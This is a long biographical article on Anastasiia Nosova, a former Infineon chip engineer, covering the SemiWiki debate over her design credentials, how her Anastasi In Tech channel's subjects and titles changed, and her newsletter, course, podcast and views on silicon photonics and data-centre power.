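# Anastasi of the YouTube Channel Anastasi In Tech: Her Career in Chip Design and Video

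## Her training and work as a chip engineer

Anastasiia Nosova, a former chip engineer, hosts Anastasi In Tech, a YouTube channel about semiconductors and the hardware that runs AI. Its videos range from transistors and chip factories to quantum computers and machines that calculate with light. She also writes a newsletter and hosts a podcast on the same subjects.

The public record of her engineering career is short. One news report names an employer, one line of biography mentions research and development, and members of an industry forum once argued over whether she is a chip designer. To follow that argument, readers need to know roughly how chip companies divide the work.

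### How a chip gets made

A chip begins as a list of requirements. Architects decide which blocks it needs (processor cores, memory, perhaps a radio) and how data will move between them. Other engineers then describe each block's behaviour in a language similar to a programming language. Verification engineers simulate that description to look for faults, because nobody can change the transistors once the chip is made. These steps make up chip design in the narrow sense.

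Software then converts the description into a circuit of logic gates, a step called logic synthesis. In the next step, called implementation or physical design, engineers place the gates on the silicon, route the wires between them and check that signals arrive on time. The finished layout goes to a fab, a factory that builds the chips layer by layer on silicon wafers. The wafers are then cut into individual chips, which are packaged and tested. Purdue University's *Semiconductor Design 101*, an introductory online course, covers many of the same steps, from architecture through synthesis and layout to verification and testing.

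Hardly anyone does every part of making a chip. SEMI's *Intro to Design and EDA*, a class that the chip industry's trade association offers to non-technical staff, starts from the point that a chip with billions of transistors takes a team whose members know different parts of the process. Universities also train people for separate parts. UCSC Extension's *Learn next-level chip design skills* offers one track in front-end design (what the circuit does) and another in back-end design (how it fits on the silicon). A good front-end designer can go years without laying out a chip and may never have worked in a fab.

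### Infineon and semiconductor R&D

The name of her former employer, Infineon, comes from The Next Web's *Soaring AI energy use sparks call to ‘fundamentally redesign’ computing* (2025). The article, dated 1 April, covers an event at which World Fund, a Berlin investment firm, presented a report on computing that uses less energy. Nosova argued there that photonic chips, which work with light, could be 100 times as energy-efficient as ordinary silicon chips. The reporter introduces her as a former chip engineer at Infineon and gives no source for the job, but the information probably came from her, either directly or through the organisers.

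Infineon is a large German semiconductor company. It makes radar and other chips for cars, microcontrollers (small single-chip computers that control machines and appliances), and chips for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Jennifer Sirrine, a vice-president there, is in charge of software for the microcontroller, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth products.

"Chip engineer" could mean many things at such a company. Infineon's staff profiles include a concept engineer who works on abstract models of radar chips so that colleagues can test how a chip will behave before any silicon exists, a system architect for commercial vehicles, and a director whose four teams support chip designers. A newspaper could fairly call any of them a chip engineer, but readers couldn't tell from that title which stages of the work they knew at first hand, and they can't tell in Nosova's case either.

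Reletter's *Deep in Tech Newsletter*, a directory entry for her newsletter, says that she started it based on her "background and experience in Semiconductor R&D". That is consistent with a job at Infineon but doesn't confirm one. Research and development is also broader than design, since it includes inventing new transistors and manufacturing processes. She most likely wrote or approved the sentence herself, so it isn't independent evidence of her background.

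Her own videos ought to be the best source. Four titles from Anastasi In Tech look relevant:

- "Q&A: About me, Work in Chip Design, Investing, Sexism, Tesla and more" (26 minutes)
- "How to Become a Hardware Engineer" (8 minutes)
- "Why you should not become a Hardware Engineer" (10 minutes)
- "New AI Learned to Design Computer Chips: The View of a Chip Designer" (13 minutes)

No transcripts of the videos have turned up, and their titles are not evidence of what she did at work. Her degree, university, job title and dates of employment are unconfirmed.

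### The argument on SemiWiki

Daniel Nenni founded SemiWiki, an online forum for people who design and make chips. EMD Group, a materials company, lists him as a podcast host and credits him with 37 years in Silicon Valley, where he has worked with chip manufacturers, makers of chip-design software and firms that license ready-made circuit designs.

In *3 New Groundbreaking Chips Explained*, a thread he opened on the forum, Nenni wrote that he enjoys the channel and finds the videos professional and very informative. But he also wrote that the videos were highly edited and that she got some things wrong, and he asked, "Is she really a semiconductor design engineer?" He answered "Maybe", but was much surer that she does not know implementation or manufacturing, and he accused her of pretending that she does. He gave no examples and asked the other members what they thought.

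The exchange most likely took place in the first half of 2024. Members discuss Blackwell, an Nvidia AI accelerator (a chip for the calculations AI models need). TechInsights' *Chip Observer* (2024) covered Blackwell's unveiling in its May issue. Members also mention chips "due out in 2025/26".

Nenni had combined a question about her job with a complaint about her accuracy, but answering one doesn't settle the other. A front-end designer could easily misjudge why a company picked one factory process over another, while a careful journalist who had never designed a chip could get it right.

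The thread contains very little about her work as an engineer. One member found no employer on her LinkedIn profile and thought a more credible person would name the company and list the chips she had designed and the manufacturing processes she had designed them for. It is reasonable to want these details, but their absence is weak evidence. Engineers can have good reasons to keep an employer's name away from a public sideline, and confidentiality agreements may cover the chips. The report in The Next Web, published about a year later, names the company. Together with the newsletter biography, it makes it likely that she did work as an engineer in the industry. But Nenni asked specifically about design, and neither source uses that word.

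The members argued about the accuracy of what she had said about Blackwell. One complained that she had oversimplified Nvidia's move from FP8 to FP4, formats that store numbers in eight bits and four bits. Eight bits allow 256 patterns and four bits only 16, so an FP4 number is far cruder, but a chip can move and multiply roughly twice as many of them in the same time. Another member doubted the complaint, thinking that Nvidia had added FP4 as an option for inference (running a model after its training is over) and had not dropped FP8. Blackwell does support both. It isn't clear whether Nosova had got this wrong or only the member who was criticising her. If she had, the mistake would count against her on design, because the choice of number format is part of a chip's architecture. Nenni had been readier to give her the benefit of the doubt on design.

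The manufacturing dispute was about why Nvidia chose an older process for Blackwell. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chip, had a process called N4 and a newer one called N3. According to one post, Nosova said Nvidia used N4 because N3 had a low yield, meaning too few of the chips on each wafer worked. The writer rejected this outright. To lay out a chip, engineers need a process design kit, the files that describe a fab's transistors and the rules for drawing them. The writer said that when Nvidia started on Blackwell, N4 had the only finished kit for high-performance chips, Intel's rival process was not ready, and Samsung's had serious yield problems. The writer also called her explanation of yield "adorable" but did not say what was wrong with it.

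A longer reply then gave her claim some support, perhaps without meaning to. Its writer could well believe that N3 was not ready in time, but thought that yield mattered too, because Blackwell is so big: over 800 square millimetres of silicon in one piece. Wafers pick up small defects at random, and a large chip is more likely to catch one. In the simplest textbook model,

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Suppose, purely for illustration, that D is 0.3 per square centimetre. About 74% of chips with an area of one square centimetre will then work. At eight square centimetres the figure is 9%. The same process can be good enough for a phone chip and hopeless for something the size of Blackwell.

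The writer argued that this is why companies tend to start a new process with small chips and move the big ones over once there are fewer defects. Nvidia had done this with its data-centre GPUs for several generations. Intel had done the same with Ivy Bridge, releasing the small processors in April 2012 and the larger server versions about a year later.

If that is right, yield was a reason to stay with N4, and the only manufacturing error anyone in the thread spelled out was at worst an incomplete answer that left out the design kit. It is hard to be more exact because the members only paraphrase her.

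The last critic, who had watched some of her videos a few years earlier, thought she drew on the same sources as other technology YouTubers and picked up their misunderstandings. This member called the result OK but "lazy" news. The complaint is about research habits, which can be poor even in an engineer. Nobody in the thread identified a specific mistake about implementation, the other subject on which Nenni had faulted her.

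## How the YouTube channel grew and changed its subjects

Nosova created her YouTube account on 4 April 2020, according to *Anastasi In Tech YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), a page by the channel-tracking company vidIQ. She may have posted her first video much later.

The oldest video listed on Anastasi In Tech in August 2025 gives advice on becoming a hardware engineer, and the second oldest recommends books. Neither title helps date the video. The third is about the M1, Apple's first processor for Macs, which the company announced on 10 November 2020. The seventh is about transistors that IBM unveiled on 6 May 2021. So she was probably making videos by early 2021, and perhaps a few months before. She may have removed earlier ones. vidIQ counted 88 videos on 8 June 2025 and the channel page showed 90 in August, though at least four had come out in between. Either she had removed some or the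 two counts covered different sets of videos.

She has not said in any published interview or article why she started the channel or when she left her engineering job to make videos. She may have covered both in her question-and-answer video. The Next Web called her a former chip engineer in April 2025, so she had left by then.

### Tesla, then AI models

The dates below come from the events the videos cover and the ages YouTube displayed for them in August 2025. The titles are given as they appeared that month.

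| Video | Length | Approximate date | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is special about Apple M1 Chip Hardware" | 12:54 | Late 2020 or early 2021 | Apple announced the M1 in November 2020 |
| "New 2nm IBM's transistors explained" | 9:48 | Mid-2021 | IBM's announcement in May 2021 |
| "Tesla AI Day 2: What's going on with DOJO" | 12:16 | Autumn 2022 | Tesla held the event on 30 September |
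| "DeepMind's AlphaTensor AI is a Game-changer !" | 11:31 | Autumn 2022 | DeepMind published the work on 5 October |
| "Claude AI Explained. How Constitutional AI Works" | 11:04 | Early 2023 | Anthropic described the method in December 2022 |
| "Meet Taichi — The Light-Speed Computer" | 18:14 | Spring 2024 | Researchers published the chip in April |
| "Probabilistic Computers Explained" | 18:45 | Late 2024 | Nine months old in August 2025 |
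| "World's First Silicon-Free Processor" | 19:03 | Spring 2025 | Four months old in August 2025 |
| "World's First 0.2nm Technology" | 23:53 | Summer 2025 | One month old in August 2025 |

Early on, the channel covered Tesla more than any other company, naming it in six of the 24 oldest titles. One video compares the chip that runs Tesla's driving software in the car with chips from Nvidia and Intel. Others are about Dojo, the supercomputer Tesla built to train that software. The first Dojo video has "(P.S. I was right !)" in its title, evidently about a prediction she had made. Tesla is not named in any listed title after the AI Day video in the table.

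By 2022 she was also covering AI accelerators from other companies. One was a processor from the British firm Graphcore, made with a technique called wafer-on-wafer. TSMC bonds a wafer of processors to a second wafer that helps supply them with power, then cuts the pair into chips. She had explained the technique three videos earlier.

AI models then became the main subject for a while. Seven of the 13 videos starting with the one on AlphaTensor are mainly about AI models or research done with them. The AlphaTensor video was still related to hardware, because AlphaTensor found ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) in fewer steps, and matrix multiplication is most of what an AI accelerator does. The Claude video was further from hardware. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. A model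 then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and those judgements guide further training.

Her biggest departure from chips was probably "The Future of Mind Uploading Technology", a 20-minute video from about autumn 2023 with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Randal Koene as guests. Mind uploading, which nobody can do, means copying a brain into a computer in enough detail for the copy to think as the original did.

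### Light, chance and new materials

About half of the 20 newest videos on the August 2025 list are about computing with light, quantum computers or replacements for silicon. In about 2022, she had already made videos about analog chips and a planned quantum computer from Intel, as well as one called "This Computer Chip is alive". By August 2025, such subjects had become a regular part of the channel.

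Light matters to chip companies because sending data quickly through copper wires takes a lot of energy, and takes more as the distance grows. Silicon photonics uses light on a silicon chip, either to carry data or to calculate, and her videos cover both uses. A 28-minute video in 2025 covered Nvidia's photonic products, which carry data between machines. These products use co-packaged optics, which put the optical links in the same package as the chip that directs the traffic. Taichi, a chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing, calculates by letting light spread and interfere as it crosses the chip.

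The video on probabilistic computers has the best surviving description. An ordinary bit stays at 0 or 1 until the computer changes it. A probabilistic bit keeps flipping between the two, and an input x sets how often it is 1:

probability of a 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When x is 0, the bit is 1 half the time, and when x is 3, it is 1 about 95% of the time. Engineers connect many of these bits so that the combinations the bits settle into most often are good solutions to a problem, such as short delivery routes. A conventional computer needs extra calculations to generate this randomness, but a probabilistic computer can get it from the physical noise in its components.

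The video's description survives in a Lifeboat Foundation repost under a different and probably earlier title, *New Computing Breakthrough achieves 100 MILLION Times GPU Performance!* The description includes an early-bird discount for a course that Nosova had announced in November 2024. It also states that the technology "reportedly allows for 100 million times better energy efficiency" than Nvidia's best GPUs. The title changes energy efficiency to performance and omits "reportedly". The change to performance is an error, because a machine could use a hundred-millionth of the energy per calculation and still be slower than a GPU. According to the timestamps, the first nine and a half minutes cover probabilistic computing and the rest covers thermodynamic computing, a related approach that uses the random motion caused by heat.

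She has retitled other videos too. "NVIDIA's New Photonic Technology Explained" has also appeared as "HUGE Microchip Breakthrough: The Secret Plan of NVIDIA", and "How AI Designs Computer Chips" has also appeared as "New Deepmind AI: This is The Future". In August 2025, all three videos had the calmer, more informative of their titles.

In autumn 2025 she returned to randomness with a video on stochastic computing. A viewer's blog post, *Anastasi on John Von Neumann's 1953 Idea for Stochastic Computing* (2025), traces the idea to von Neumann. Stochastic computing represents a number as a stream of random bits, and the share of bits that are 1s is the number's value. To multiply 0.5 by 0.4, the chip feeds two independent streams into a single AND gate, which outputs a 1 only when both inputs are 1. That happens about 20% of the time, so the output stream represents 0.2. Ordinary multiplication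 needs far more circuitry, but with stochastic computing, halving the typical error takes four times as many bits. The blogger had never heard of the idea and followed the video up with a history of the field and two research papers.

### Factories, and Tesla again

Chip factories became a regular subject in late 2025. In a video about Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas, Anastasi first explains that Samsung sank 20,000 concrete shafts through the soil to keep the foundations still, because machines that print features a few nanometres wide can't tolerate vibration. She also covers the power lines, the water recycling and the decision to switch the plant from a 4 nm process to a 2 nm one, which raised costs and caused delays.

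Her written account of the same plant, *Inside the new $50 billion chip factory in Texas* (2025), suggests how she builds an explanation. She calls the factory a marvel on paper, says it is already failing before it has opened, and promises to show why. She then presents the engineering as the answer to that question.

She used a similar structure in "This New Chip Factory Could Save America", about the Terafab, a 2 nm factory that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build in Texas. *Tesla-SpaceX Terafab* (2026), a written summary of the video dated 16 April 2026, describes how she first questions whether the plan is sane, since even chipmakers with decades of experience struggle, and then explores why it might be brilliant. The factory's target is a terawatt of AI chips a year, measured by the power they draw, or about a billion chips at roughly a kilowatt each. The summary also calls the presenter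 "a chip design engineer", though its writer may have taken this from the video.

The previous month she had covered an American start-up that wants to print chips with X-rays. X-rays have shorter wavelengths than the 13.5-nanometre ultraviolet light used in today's most advanced chip-printing machines, so they could in principle draw finer patterns.

### Two videos about smaller transistors

The 2021 video on IBM's transistors and the 2025 video on "0.2nm technology" are both about how much further transistors can shrink, but the later one is almost two and a half times as long. The channel's videos have also become longer in general, though by less. The median length is about 11 minutes for the ten oldest videos and about 19 minutes for the ten newest.

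The video "New 2nm IBM's transistors explained" covers the transistors in IBM's 2021 test chips. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one part, the gate, controls the current through another, the channel. In the most advanced chips then on sale, the channel was an upright fin of silicon with the gate around three sides. IBM's test chips used a stack of thin horizontal sheets instead, and the gate surrounded each one completely. This gave the gate better control of the current, so less leaked through when the switch was off.

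"World's First 0.2nm Technology" is harder to defend. A silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across, so nobody could make a working silicon transistor that small. Chip companies name generations of technology with these figures, which stopped matching any measured length long ago. The gate on IBM's "2 nm" transistor, for example, was about 12 nanometres long. Imec, a Belgian research centre, has published a roadmap that puts a 0.2 nm generation in about 2036.

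The video was most likely about a plan of this kind. In August 2025, a few weeks after it came out, Nosova's *Deep in Tech Newsletter* carried an issue called "The New Chip Industry Roadmap", on scaling from 3 nm to 0.2 nm. A roadmap is a reasonable subject for a 24-minute video, but it isn't a world first. She presumably knew how little the nanometre figure means, because in about 2022 she had made a video called "What is wrong with 5nm, 3nm, 1nm.. CPU Technology Nodes explained".

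The two titles fit a wider change. Six of the 12 oldest titles name a company or one of its products, and none contains the word "breakthrough". Among the 12 newest in August 2025, only one names a company and four promise a breakthrough. Viewers could tell from the early titles what a video was about, but a title like "This New Technology Will Power Everything" doesn't identify the technology.

The titles may not reflect the quality of the videos. The description of the probabilistic-computing video, for example, was more carefully worded than its title. Without transcripts, it isn't possible to say whether her explanations of transistors have become better or worse.

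### The audience and the About text

| Date | Subscribers | Videos | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2025 | 260,000 | 88 | 14.34 million |
| August 2025 | about 296,000 | 90 | not shown |

The channel gained about 10,000 subscribers in the 30 days to 8 June 2025, according to vidIQ's daily log. It must have grown faster over the summer to reach 296,000 by August. No dated count for 2026 is on record.

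The channel had about 807,000 views in those 30 days, half of them on five days. It had fewer than 5,000 views on 27 May and more than 125,000 two days later. New videos are the most likely cause of the peaks, although vidIQ's log doesn't break down views by video.

Recent videos have done well by the channel's own standards. In June the average was about 163,000 views per video. In August the channel page showed view counts for 11 videos from the previous nine months, and they averaged about 317,000. YouTube may have favoured popular videos when choosing which to show, so the average for all videos from that period could be lower. Of the 11, the video about the silicon-free processor had the most views, with 430,000, and "AI Has Never Been Able To Do It - Until Now" had the fewest, with 130,000.

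The channel's About text changed that summer. In June it began "A tech show on Computing and AI", followed by a promise to decode the world's most important industries. By August it read "Podcast on the future of technology", followed by a request to subscribe. Both versions included an invitation for brands to get in touch.

The word "podcast" probably had more to do with Anastasi's separate audio podcast, *Deep In Tech*, than with long conversations on the channel. The ten newest videos in August were all between 15 and 24 minutes long, and the audio podcast reached its fifth episode on 29 September. The podcast and the channel overlap, and in March 2026 the notes to the podcast's X-ray episode referred listeners to YouTube for the full version.

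## Her newsletter, course, podcast and current focus

Besides the channel, Nosova has started a newsletter in about 2022, a course in November 2024 and a podcast in July 2025. All three deal with the same industry as the videos, and she often covers one subject in several formats.

### The newsletter

Nosova publishes the *Deep in Tech Newsletter* on Substack. In June 2026, Reletter counted 34 issues and put the newsletter's start four years earlier. At least half of the issues have come out since late September 2024. Her pace is uneven, with issues on consecutive days in November 2024 and none between 8 April and 24 August 2025, according to the newsletter's archive.

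Subscriptions bring in some money, but there is no record of the price or the number of paying readers. Four of the five newest issues in June 2026 were for paying subscribers only. The other was about the Terafab, the Texas chip factory she also covered on YouTube.

Paid issues sometimes return to subjects Nosova has already covered for free. One from about March 2026 is about ternary computing, which she had explained in a free podcast episode the previous October. Ternary computing uses digits with three possible values instead of two. Each digit carries more information (log₂3, or about 1.58 bits), so a computer needs 13 ternary digits to count to a million, compared with 20 binary ones. She opens the paid issue by writing that every chip has relied on binary for 70 years and that "No one ever questioned it". Taken literally, that's wrong, and she knew it, because the podcast episode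 was about Setun, a ternary computer that Soviet engineers built in the 1950s, and a recent Huawei patent that could revive the approach.

Other subjects have also appeared in both places, in either order:

| Subject | Podcast | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's return to advanced chipmaking | 13 August 2025 | 14 September 2025 |
| TSMC's Fab 21 in Arizona | 29 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 |
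| Ternary computing | 6 October 2025 | About March 2026 |
| xAI's Colossus 2 data centre | 23 November 2025 | 26 October 2025 |
| Co-packaged optics | 18 January 2026 | About March 2026 |

### The course

Nosova announced the course, "Mastering the Semiconductor Industry", in the newsletter on 17 November 2024 and promised readers a bonus. She soon offered an early-bird discount under a YouTube video, so the course was not free. Its price, syllabus and enrolment are unknown. Judging only by its title, it may cover companies and markets more than circuit design.

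Anastasi may have stopped selling her course. Her full notes for the five podcast episodes from December 2025 to mid-March 2026 link to her YouTube channel, newsletter, LinkedIn page and Instagram account but don't mention a course.

### The podcast and the company

*Deep In Tech* began on 30 July 2025 with a 14-minute episode on spintronics, which uses electrons' spin, a magnetic property, as well as their charge. By 26 March 2026 Anastasi had published 16 episodes, or about one every 16 days. Rephonic, a podcast directory, still listed 16 in early June, and no later episode has been found. The newsletter continued, with an issue on data centres in space in about May.

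Half the episodes run less than 19 minutes and the longest lasts 33. Nosova appears to present most of them alone. The podcast directory Rephonic lists guests for only three: Dhanush Radhakrishna of Clone Robotics, which is building an android with artificial muscles; Christian Weedbrook of Xanadu, a quantum-computing company; and Serge Biesemans of Imec, the Belgian research centre. Rephonic misspells the last two names, probably because software took them from the audio, so it may have missed other guests.

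The podcast seems to have a tiny audience compared with the channel. CastFox, another directory, estimates that each episode gets at most 1,000 listeners in its first 30 days or so, whereas her YouTube videos average well over 100,000 views. The listener figure comes from a model and could be far off. Rephonic shows a rating of 4.9 out of 5 from only 30 people. One of them gave it five stars but hated having to use a podcast app and asked her to put the episodes on YouTube. Her notes for several later episodes link to a full version there.

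The podcast is free, and the full notes for those five episodes list no sponsor. No public statement from her about sponsorship has come to light, but she invites brands to contact her through the channel, so advertising may pay for some of her work.

The copyright line on Anastasi's podcast lists Deep in Tech GmbH, a private limited company of a type common in German-speaking countries. The company shares its name with the podcast and the newsletter, and she presumably owns or runs it. It is unclear whether the company also handles the channel and the course.

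Journalists sometimes call the YouTube channel a podcast. The Next Web described her as the host of the Anastasi In Tech podcast in April 2025, almost four months before the first episode of *Deep In Tech*.

### Silicon photonics, from Munich to co-packaged optics

The Next Web was reporting on the Future of Green Computing, an event in Munich on 1 April 2025. World Fund presented its report there with Dealroom, which collects data on start-ups, and Ignite, Intel's programme for young technology companies. They had identified 65 start-ups working on greener computing, 54 of them European, which had raised $900 million between them. They recommended optical computing, among other technologies.

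Nosova called photonic chips "one of the most important developments in computing right now". The reporter gives no basis for her claim of a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency and doesn't explain what she was comparing. She could have meant the energy to move a bit of data, the energy for one multiplication or the electricity bill of a whole machine, and these can differ enormously. Suppose light does one part of a computer's work for a hundredth of the energy, and that this part used to take a share f of the total. The whole machine then becomes more efficient by a factor of

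1 / (1 − f + f/100)

If f is 50%, the machine is only about twice as efficient, and even if f is 90%, it is about nine times as efficient. An optical computer also uses energy to power its lasers and to convert electrical signals into light and back. A hundredfold gain may be possible for particular operations, but it probably wouldn't cut a data centre's bill by the same factor.

The case for using light to carry data is easier to make. In a large AI system, thousands of GPUs each do part of a calculation and then exchange results before they can continue. If the calculation takes ten milliseconds and the exchange another five, the GPUs spend a third of their time waiting. Faster GPUs don't shorten the exchange, and copper wires struggle at higher data rates because electrical signals fade more quickly. Light loses very little strength in a glass fibre. According to Columbia Engineering's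 *Optimizing Data Centers*, one link can also carry several streams of data in different colours, because the colours don't interfere. The same page says that linking chips directly with light provides more than 100 times the bandwidth, but this doesn't support Nosova's figure, which is for energy.

A week after the Munich event, she sent out a newsletter issue called "The Future of Data Centers", subtitled "Today is a bright day for photonics". On 30 August she followed it with "Lightmatter's Photonic Superchip". The chip was evidently the Passage M1000, which Lightmatter, an American start-up, had announced on the day of the Munich event.

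The M1000 is an interposer, a base that other chips sit on and exchange data through. It doesn't run AI models itself. In its announcement, published by TechPowerUp as *Lightmatter Unveils Passage M1000 Photonic Superchip* (2025), Lightmatter explains that processors normally send and receive data only at their edges. This becomes a problem as chips grow, because doubling the width and height of a square chip gives four times the area for computing but only twice the edge for connections. Lightmatter puts the optical links underneath, so data can enter and leave across the whole surface. The interposer covers more than 4,000 square millimetres, about five times the area of one of the large pieces of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell, and can carry a total of 114 terabits a second.

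"Superchip" is Lightmatter's term. The Tom's Hardware headline *Lightmatter unveils high-performance photonic 'superchip', claims world's fastest AI interconnect* puts the word in quotation marks and presents the speed record as the company's claim. Nosova used the word in her title without quotation marks.

She gave her fullest published account of her interest in photonics in *The Future of AI Is Forged in Silicon*, an interview with Brian Tristam Williams for the electronics magazine Elektor. Asked which technology would do most to change AI computing, she said she expected a combination but was most excited about silicon photonics, "not just for connecting chips, but for computing itself". She also told engineers and start-ups that the best opportunities were where electronics and photonics meet. The surviving copy, on Elektor's sister site eeNews Europe, has no date. Williams calls Nvidia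 a $4 trillion company, so the interview probably took place between July 2025, when Nvidia first reached that value, and October 2025, when it passed $5 trillion.

She is enthusiastic about both optical links, which carry data as light, and computers that calculate with light, which are much further from everyday use. Nvidia already has products that use optical links, and many people in the industry expect the links to spread. *Silicon Photonics In The Data Center*, an opinion article in Semiconductor Engineering, predicts that they will replace copper for all data-centre connections in about five years. Lightmatter, which sells the optical replacement, expects optical cables to replace the copper between GPUs and memory first, according to Semafor's *Data center buildout spurs new laser development* (2026). Nosova said in the interview that computers that calculate with light offer major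 gains in speed and efficiency, but she gave no figures this time.

By January 2026 she was concentrating on the links. Her 24-minute podcast episode that month explained co-packaged optics, and in its notes she calls copper the biggest bottleneck in AI infrastructure. Around March she wrote a paid newsletter issue on the same technology, subtitled "Crossing the Last Two Centimeters". The subtitle presumably refers to the short stretch of copper that still separates a processor from its optical link.

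She was still interested in the more speculative uses. In October 2025 she had made an episode on Xanadu's light-based quantum computer, and in December one on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The December episode's notes include "Why computing with light beats electrons", a much stronger claim than a case for optical cables.

### Power, data centres and fabs

Nosova told Williams that power was an even bigger challenge than the connections between chips, and that whoever secures cheap, abundant electricity will win the AI race. She based part of her argument on figures from the research group Epoch AI, which show hardware performance improving by a factor of 1.3 a year while demand for computing grows four- to fivefold. If both figures hold, the number of chips has to grow more than threefold every year, and the number of power stations can't grow that fast. But Epoch's four-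 to fivefold figure is for the computing used to train leading AI models. Total demand for AI computing, which includes running the models for customers, may not grow at the same rate.

She is also interested in how data centres convert electricity to the low voltages that chips need. Equipment in newer AI data centres may receive power at 800 volts, while a processor core needs about 0.7. A chip that uses 1,000 watts would draw 1.25 amps at the higher voltage and more than 1,400 at the lower one. The energy a wire loses as heat rises with the square of the current, so engineers want to keep the voltage high until the electricity is almost at the chip. Nosova called this conversion critical and often overlooked, and recommended that start-ups enter the field.

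Power is also the main theme of her work on large data centres. In the podcast episode on Colossus 2, which xAI is building for a million GPUs, she asks why AI companies are turning into energy companies. In a newsletter issue from about January 2026, she describes Rainier, Amazon's site in Indiana, as having close to a million AI processors and drawing up to two gigawatts. That is roughly two kilowatts per processor, including cooling and everything else on the site. At the end of March 2026, she released an episode on FuriosaAI, a South Korean company whose chips specialise in running AI models and can therefore waste less energy than a GPU.

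She called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre in November 2025 and said the same of Meta's Hyperion in March 2026. Both claims could be right if she was using different measures or judging the centres at different stages, since Meta plans to expand Hyperion to five gigawatts over several years.

The notes to the Hyperion episode describe electricity, "not algorithms", as the real constraint on AI. Her comments to Williams suggest she is less sure. She told him that if a lab with closed models made a sudden leap in performance, some centralisation of control would be inevitable. A lab that made such a leap through better algorithms would have got ahead without securing more electricity than its rivals. Her view that electricity is the constraint works better as a claim about the next few years of construction than as a prediction of which lab will get ahead.

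Fabs are her other recurring subject. In the episode on Fab 21, she explains how TSMC supplies its Arizona factory with water, acids and gases, keeps desert dust out of the cleanrooms, and relies on suppliers in other countries for an "American" plant. Another episode covers Japan's $67 billion attempt to rebuild its chip industry, much of it through a new company called Rapidus. In January 2026 she turned to a laboratory where researchers develop transistors years before any factory makes them. She and her guest, Biesemans, discussed, among other things, what comes after today's designs. One candidate is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Chips use pairs of two transistor types, normally placed side by side, and a CFET stacks one on top of the other to save space.

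Williams also asked her whether a few companies would end up controlling the most powerful computers. She said this was already happening, but she worried more about a handful of AI labs than about the cloud companies that supply their data centres. The two groups overlap, because xAI and Meta train their own models and are building the giant sites she has covered, while Google sells cloud computing and develops AI. She thought labs that release their models openly offered a realistic way to spread access.

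Nosova considered this a matter of strategic autonomy for Europe and wanted more investment in chip development, data centres and AI. Daria Saharova, a founding partner at World Fund, had made a similar appeal in Munich for venture capital and government support. Saharova put the need at about €1 trillion for climate technology as a whole, including greener computing.
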